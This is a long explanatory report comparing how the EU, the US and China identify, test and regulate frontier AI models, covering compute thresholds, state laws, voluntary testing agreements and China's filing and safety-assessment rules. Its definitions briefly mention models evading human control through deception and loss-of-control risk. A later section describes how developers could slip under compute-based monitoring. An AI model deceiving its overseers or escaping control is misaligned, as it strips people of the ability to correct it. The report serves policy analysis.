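# AI Regulation in the EU, the US and China and the Limits of Government Monitoring of Frontier Models

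## What overseeing frontier AI requires and how three governments began

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them, and people use them to write software, do research and look for weaknesses in computer systems. Some of those abilities worry governments, since a model that can find flaws in a bank's software could help thieves as well as the bank. The European Union, the United States and China have each begun to monitor frontier AI and, to differing degrees, to regulate it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that surveyed AI regulation in May 2024, chose the same three governments because they had jurisdiction over nearly all the leading laboratories and AI infrastructure. The EU matters here mostly as a market, because its rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models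 to Europeans.

### The basic terms

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights little by little. Anyone who obtains the weights has the model, so rules on frontier AI often deal with theft.

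The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes general-purpose models as models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own tools and services. EU law adds a category for the most advanced of these models, those that may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as a biological incident or a model escaping human control.

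"Frontier" is harder to define, because the frontier moves. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the first joint safety promises by American companies, covered only models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. Read literally, that excludes a new model that only equals the best one already released. Later laws and orders define the frontier differently, some by a model's dangerous abilities and others by the effort that went into training it.

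The usual measure of that effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a machine's speed.) Regulators like compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Convergence Analysis noted that capability tracks compute closely but also depends heavily on algorithms and data quality.

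An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might check whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw, or whether it gives a beginner useful help with a biological weapon. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the model fail.

### The overseer's job

A public body that wants to oversee such models must first identify the models and developers that matter. It then needs to learn what training is under way, who can access the weights, and what the company's own tests found, which at first only the developer knows. Because company documents cover only what the company chose to measure, the overseer also needs to run its own tests, which requires both access to the model and staff who know how to probe it.

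A model may do things in extended use that it never did in testing, so the overseer has to hear about such incidents quickly, including those that happen inside the company before release. It also has to check developers' claims against sources they do not control, such as an outside auditor, an employee willing to speak or a data centre's records. Finally, it must be able to make a company fix a fault, hold back a model or withdraw one. A government without that power can still monitor, but it depends on the companies' consent for nearly everything it learns.

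Governments can regulate AI at different points in the chain from chip to user. Convergence Analysis called this choice the point of regulation. In 2024 it found that the United States focused on chips, a natural choice when American companies held 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, while the EU focused on the models that companies offer for commercial use. China regulated services that reach the public. A government that regulates at one of these points sees little of what happens at the others.

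### China: one technology at a time

China wrote binding rules first. Its lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), oversees the internet and has dealt with AI piece by piece. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide, calls this a "small-incision" approach.

China's first targeted AI rules, in force from 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a user sees. Officials feared that platforms could use it to steer public opinion without transparency or accountability. Providers whose services can influence opinion or mobilise people must therefore file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and undergo security assessments. According to Convergence Analysis, the resulting registry was the first national one of its kind. The CAC later extended it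 to large language models.

China's rules on "deep synthesis" took effect in 2023. They cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes, and introduced real-name checks on users and labels on synthetic content. That July, the CAC and other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in direct response to the excitement over ChatGPT. Providers must use lawful training data, prevent unlawful output and handle complaints. Those whose services fall under the filing regime must complete the filing before launch.

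The 2023 measures apply to services for the Chinese public and exclude research and development that the public cannot access. This exclusion probably matters more for the oversight of frontier models than any of the duties, because a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without triggering the filing requirement. Ethics-review measures in force since March 2026 apply earlier in development and require organisations to submit AI work to an internal ethics committee. Certain high-risk projects, such as highly autonomous AI for safety-critical settings, may also go to outside experts.

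The Chinese government's main aims in regulating AI are control of information and social stability. Convergence Analysis found that each of the early rules referred to "Core Socialist Values", and that their wording was broad enough for the CAC to interpret as it saw fit. But the government also wants an AI industry, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention and security supervision. The Ministry of Public Security pursues AI-enabled fraud and other crime, and the State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection. China has no agency that works only on AI, and Legal 500 describes the CAC as the coordinator among these bodies.

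### The United States: promises, a reporting plan, and testing by consent

The United States began with voluntary commitments, which President Biden's administration sought from AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted them in July 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

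The companies agreed to have internal and outside testers red-team major new models before release, with attention to biological and cyber risks and to a model's capacity to copy itself. They also agreed to guard unreleased weights, share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

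Biden then signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. This one drew on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.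 A model with such abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards against their use.

Developers were to report their current and planned training runs, the security around them, who owned and held the model weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. Owners of large computing clusters were to report the clusters' location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these requirements would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences) and to any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would need a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. The department was also to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers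 who trained large models on their machines.

This plan went further than any later federal effort to identify models and obtain information about them. Officials would have learned of a large training run while it was still being planned, and they could have compared the developer's reports with those from the owners of the computers. The plan was weaker on the later steps, because the companies themselves were to supply the test results and the reporting provisions gave nobody the power to stop a training run.

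The order lasted less than fifteen months. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked it and 77 other actions through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Three days later he signed a replacement policy, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set the goal of sustaining "America's global AI dominance" and directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal. A further order in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) referred to "a race with adversaries for supremacy", called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

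The US government continued testing frontier models after the change of administration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models by agreement with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024 and have since been renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these as covering evaluations before deployment.

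A month later Trump signed an order on voluntary early government access to frontier models. The law-firm commentary on Mondaq called it "a notable departure" for an administration that had resisted most proposals of the kind. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the order followed months of reported debate among officials over the capacity of advanced models to speed up cyberattacks. But under a clause in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

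On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a document of voluntary commitments to safety practices. It deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Three years after the first commitments, the federal government was still relying on voluntary ones. Binding duties have come from the states, and the law firm Pillsbury points to laws on frontier models in California and New York.

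Both administrations have pursued national security and a technological lead over China, although they disagreed about how much regulation was compatible with those goals. In 2024 Convergence Analysis observed that the only binding federal measures on AI were the export controls of October 2022, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Trump's June 2026 order has the same aims. Its opening policy statement includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and the next section directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of government computers.

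### The European Union: a law first, enforcement later

The EU put nearly everything into one statute. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and built it around uses of AI. The law bans some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, requires transparency for some others and leaves the rest largely alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the law's aims as safety, fundamental rights and "human-centric AI", along with more investment and uptake. The law reads much like European product safety law, extended to protect people's rights as well.

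That scheme suits a tool with one job much better than a model that can both sort job applications and write malware, and after ChatGPT appeared the legislators added separate provisions for general-purpose models. The Act became law in 2024. Duties for the providers of those models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for another year, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Until then, no European supervisor could penalise a breach.

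The supervisor is the AI Office, part of the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses of AI, so one body can be responsible for a frontier model and another for a product built on it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

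### What has changed since May 2024

The Convergence Analysis survey warned that it would gradually go out of date, but it is a useful baseline partly because it stated what it expected to happen. It cautioned that a new president could easily reverse an executive order, and eight months later Trump reversed the order it had described as the centre of American policy. It also expected a comprehensive Chinese AI law, though not before late 2024. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 reports no official draft. Scholars have published model laws, one of which includes licences for high-risk AI, but these have no legal force.

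The US has also changed how it singles out models. In 2024 the survey described federal policy as a system based on computing power, with limits on chips for China and reporting thresholds for domestic developers. The reporting thresholds ended with Biden's order. Trump's June 2026 order relies on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

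The EU still has a single binding law under a central office, as the survey described, although amendments have delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. The risks the AI Office monitors have changed more. The survey described protecting citizens' rights as the EU's main concern, with examples from schools, jobs and courts. When enforcement began in 2026, the European Commission listed chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control alongside threats to fundamental rights. Chinese rule-makers have moved a little in the same direction. According to Legal 500, loss of human control over safety-critical applications was one of the concerns behind the 2026 ethics measures. The three governments still have different aims, but the risks they list overlap more than before.

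The three systems in December 2026 compare as follows.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | AI Act of 2024, with separate duties for general-purpose models | Voluntary federal agreements and commitments; laws in some states, including California and New York | Separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI; no general AI law |
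| Lead body | AI Office | CAISI for testing; National Security Agency for designating models under the June 2026 order | CAC |
| Where oversight starts | The model, once its provider offers it in the EU | The model before release, if the developer agrees | The service, before it reaches the public |
| Main source of information | Required documentation and formal requests | What developers choose to share; state-law duties | Filings and security assessments |
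| Means of compulsion | Fines and limits on market access, since August 2026 | No federal licence or preclearance; enforcement under state law | Mandatory filing for covered services; enforcement campaigns |
| Chief aim | Product safety and fundamental rights | National security and technological lead | Control of information and social stability |

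## Deciding which models and developers are covered

The EU and several US states use training compute to decide which models and developers their rules cover, and the states also use a revenue test. The US federal government relies on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, while China's rules depend on whether the public can use the service. A developer can therefore have duties for a model in the EU but none for the same model in California or China.

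### The European Union's two compute lines

The AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform. Developers could not easily tell whether their models met that definition, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is likely to qualify if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission chose that figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, essentially the same as its weights.) A model that used as much compute but can only transcribe speech could still fall outside the definition.

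The Commission's earlier working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^23 FLOP in the final guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Even the higher threshold covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

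The Act's important threshold for frontier oversight is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Act presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold pose systemic risk, and it gives their providers heavier duties. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must submit its compute estimate and the method behind it. Developers plan the size of large training runs in advance, so the Commission should often hear of such a model before it is finished.

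The Act allows exceptions to this presumption in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the factors it should weigh: the number of parameters, the data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its reach. A model is presumed to have a large reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

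The EU's underlying test is a model's capability and impact, with compute as a shortcut. The Commission can cover a small but dangerous model only by designating it. The weakness of this route is that providers don't have to notify the Commission of models below the compute threshold, so officials or the panel must notice them on their own. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases.

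### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. The computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token, then about four more operations per parameter to work backwards through the model and calculate how each parameter should change.

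A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a little under the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its published figures of 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's, which is 10^26. The table adds two hypothetical models, one at each end of the scale, and assumes that all four generate text.

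| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | At the marker for general-purpose models | Not a frontier model |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose model | Not a frontier model |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
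| 2 trillion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and N in the formula should count only those. For example, if a model has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the total for the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, which has about one-fourteenth as many parameters.

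### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it a little further on their own data. If every such company became the provider of a new model, the AI Office would have thousands of providers to supervise. The Commission therefore presumes that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original compute is unknown and can't be estimated, Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

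Few companies will reach the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the compute used in its original training. Reaching the threshold would take more than five trillion tokens. The Commission also expected few current modifications to qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

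The rule keeps small firms out, but it measures how much work went into a change, which is a poor guide to the change's effect. A modest amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. The Commission can still treat a small modification as significant, because the legal question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. Officials judge that case by case, but only for modifications they know about.

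### Compute and revenue in the American states

California's threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in Biden's revoked executive order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much computing power. Because the definition depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, a small firm that adapts another company's frontier model appears to fall outside it.

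A second test defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, not just from AI. A subsidiary of a retailer could therefore qualify as large at once, while a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not, however capable its model. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, although smaller frontier developers must make some basic disclosures and report incidents.

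New York now uses the same two tests as California. Its law, the RAISE Act, originally used compute to decide which developers were large. An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The compute threshold is also the same, at 10^26 operations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. Shared thresholds let developers measure once for all the states that use them, but an error in a threshold would recur in each state.

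### Tests that do not count compute

The classified test in the June 2026 executive order directly measures hacking ability, one of the dangers that worry officials, and it would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold missed. But officials can apply the test only once a model exists. Developers cannot read the classified standard in advance, and outsiders cannot judge whether the National Security Agency has set it sensibly. The test might also never cover a model that is poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

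China's filing duty covers generative AI services that are open to the Chinese public and have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The CAC had used the phrase in a 2018 regulation that covered forums, blogs, chat groups, live streams and other channels through which people can express opinions or organise. The duty has no minimum for compute, capability or revenue, so the provider of a small public chatbot may have to file while the owner of a far more powerful internal model does not. Filings therefore help find a frontier model only if it is also a public product.

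### The case for compute

Regulators were first drawn to compute because it can be estimated early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, lists two other advantages: there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to confirm how much was used. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is an objective quantity that every frontier training run needs, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody thought to test for.

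The other advantage of a high threshold is that it exempts most of the industry. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. An agency with a small staff could monitor that many runs. The paper assumes, however, that governments will raise the threshold over time so that it still covers only a few systems.

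### How capability slips under the line

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a compute threshold protects the public only if two conditions hold: models below the threshold are safe enough to leave unregulated, and advanced models can be trained only on large clusters that someone monitors. Several developments are making the first condition less likely to hold.

Better algorithms can bring a capable model under a compute threshold. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has continued, a developer that needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, could match the result 28 months later with about 1.8 × 10^24, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The estimate is uncertain, with a range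 of roughly five to fourteen months, and it is based on how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. But even at the slow end of the range, the developer would now need only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Act would not presume the new model dangerous even though it was as capable as the old one.

Developers can also stay under the compute threshold through distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The AI Act's recitals count compute spent on generating synthetic training data towards the total, but a distilled model can still fall below the threshold because generating answers takes relatively little compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating a trillion tokens of text with the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the 70-billion-parameter model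 on them would add about 4 × 10^23. The smaller model's total would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to roughly 7.5 × 10^24, still under the threshold, even though it would have learned from a model well above it.

Developers have also changed how they spend compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute used in pre-training, the first long pass through the data, as an example of a measure that became an unreliable proxy for capability. Two other uses of compute have grown in importance relative to pre-training. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. California expressly counts this compute, and the EU's cumulative total includes it. However, an outsider who applies the 6ND formula to a model's published size and data will miss it and underestimate the total.

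Training thresholds don't count the compute used when people run a model, which specialists call inference. A model can get better results by reasoning longer, or by attempting a problem a thousand times and keeping the best answer, without any increase in its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to inference. The paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold: using inference heavily, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model that someone has already trained. Inference is probably the hardest to bring under a threshold, because the customer often decides how much compute to use and the developer cannot know the amount in advance.

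### How ordinary models rise above it

Larger budgets and faster chips, however, let more companies reach a given compute threshold. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second (a realistic rate for the leading chips of 2023), performs 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in about nine and a half months. A month on a cluster of that size is expensive, but many companies far from the frontier can afford it, and newer chips shorten the time.

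David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP mainly on this ground. In October he wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Leading models now take around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, and on 30 November he argued that rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

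His arithmetic is correct, but the proposal Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover a developer only if it also had more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A typical start-up meets neither threshold. The objection is stronger against the EU's presumption, which has no financial test.

There is disagreement about whether the compute threshold should mark the most advanced models of the day or the models that can cause a catastrophe, and no single number can do both for long. To mark the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as budgets grow, and 10^25 is already too low. To mark dangerous models, it should fall as algorithms improve, regardless of what competitors have built, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2024 can still do so in 2026. Anthropic takes the second view when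 it warns that the compute needed for a dangerous model may decline. California's legislators chose the first, but they wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Proposed replacements

Some proposals define the frontier by how well models perform. *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition, under which a model must outperform all others that have been widely available for at least twelve months. These thresholds rise as models improve, without a legislature having to revise them. But somebody has to choose the benchmarks, and a developer cannot be sure whether a model is covered until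 it has trained it. A dangerous model would also no longer be covered once it fell more than a year behind the best.

Other proposals keep the compute threshold and add financial ones. HR 9925, a bill pending in Congress, would retain the 10^26 threshold for models. According to PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*, a developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A further tier would begin at $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Spending on AI is a more relevant measure than revenue, but because the bill requires both, a laboratory with huge spending and no product to sell would escape the upper tiers. Anthropic's version, which requires only one of the two, would cover it. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, applies a revenue threshold even to ordinary frontier developers,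 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, whereas California has none for that group.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was sceptical of thresholds based on the developer alone and equally opposed to using compute alone. It suggested that compute might work best as an easy first filter to identify companies that deserve a closer look, and *Beyond Training* reaches much the same position. This seems the best use of compute. The threshold can be low because crossing it would require only a notification and perhaps a test, and heavier duties could then depend on the test results. The EU's system already works roughly this way, except that the heavier duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

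In November 2026 California's government went further and recommended state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature agreed and took "all" literally, the compute threshold would no longer determine which companies had duties, though it might still determine how many duties each had.

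### Who counts, and who can move the line

In every compute-based system, developers calculate their own training compute. They can use the 6ND formula, or multiply the number of chips by their running time and achieved speed. The two methods give slightly different totals, which matters only near a threshold. The EU's AI Office at least receives the estimate and the method. California's definition does not require the state to confirm whether a company is a frontier developer, so a company that has miscounted may never identify itself as one. Outsiders rarely know the number of tokens or chips, and independent checks would need data-centre records or an auditor with access.

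Training spread over many sites would make those checks harder. *The Closing Window* describes how a developer could assemble a large amount of computing power from clusters that are each too small for anyone to monitor. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The paper concedes that lowering the permitted size would make monitoring more intrusive and that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

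The EU and California also differ in who can revise the figures. The Commission can change the EU's threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. An earlier version of California's bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's Department of Technology now recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, with others every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

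According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the law also requires the department to favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training or deployment, and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria all favour compute over a capability test, whatever the department concludes about the 10^26 threshold. HR 9925 would require a federal official to review its thresholds at least every two years and allow the official to raise them. That would address Sacks's complaint about ordinary models, but not the problem of dangerous models that need less compute each year.

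## Filing and testing a service in China before public release

Chinese oversight starts with the service, so a developer deals with the regulator mainly shortly before launch. A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public normally files twice, first for the algorithm and then for the generative AI service. A company that only builds an application on someone else's filed model can register the application locally instead of making the second filing.

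### How a developer gets a filing number

Algorithm filing is the older and easier procedure. It began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and the deep synthesis rules extended it to software that generates content. Within ten working days of launch, a covered provider must enter its name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment report in the CAC's online system. The CAC then has thirty working days to process a complete application and issue a number. Because providers may file after launch, the procedure only registers services and cannot prevent their release.

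Developers complete the generative AI filing before launch, and officials review it. The 2023 interim measures mention only a security assessment and algorithm filing, but the CAC used that provision to create a separate procedure for generative models. The developer applies to the cyberspace office of its province or province-level city, such as Beijing. Officials there check the papers and usually ask for a test account so they can question the model themselves. They may send the application back for corrections. Once satisfied, they pass it to the national CAC, which reviews it, issues a filing number and publishes the entry.

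The application normally includes a form, the safety assessment report, the service agreement, the rules for the people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. These materials describe a model the developer has already trained. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out how to prepare the assessment report. Developers could do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency. If they did it themselves, the company's legal representative had to sign the report, along with the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part. A developer could report that it only partly met the requirements, as long as it explained the shortfall. The document did not specify what should happen next, so officials had to decide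 whether a partial result was good enough.

According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), local offices register applications that call a filed model directly, for example through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). Registration is a shorter process than filing. The national office has already reviewed the model, so a second full review would add little unless the application uses the model in an unusual way. A live application must prominently display the model's name and the filing or registration number, which lets a user or an inspector trace the application to a filed model.

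### What the safety assessment measures

The national standard for the assessment is now GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it does not bind developers by itself. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, and a developer that ignored it would have to persuade officials that some other assessment was as good. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

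The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, gender or health. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to physical or mental health. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical or financial information.

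Developers write their own test questions. The main bank must hold at least 2,000, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, and the developer can distribute the rest as it likes. It must update the bank at least once a month. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand, then repeat the process with software such as keyword filters or classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories). Each time, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The pass rate applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering by the finished service.

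Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One holds questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The other holds questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. This second bank must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and occupation. The model therefore has to answer many political questions without saying anything on the list of risks, so a developer cannot pass by training it to keep silent about politics.

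The training data must also pass tests. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a term that covers the first 29 risks. After filtering, at least 96% of items must be clean in a manual check of a 4,000-item sample, and at least 98% must be clean in a software check of a larger sample.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a text chatbot and puts it through these tests. The table gives invented results next to the standard's requirements.

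| Test | Minimum sample | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 3,880 clean (97%) |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% clean | 98.5% clean |
| Answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 930 clean (93%) |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 918 clean (91.8%) |
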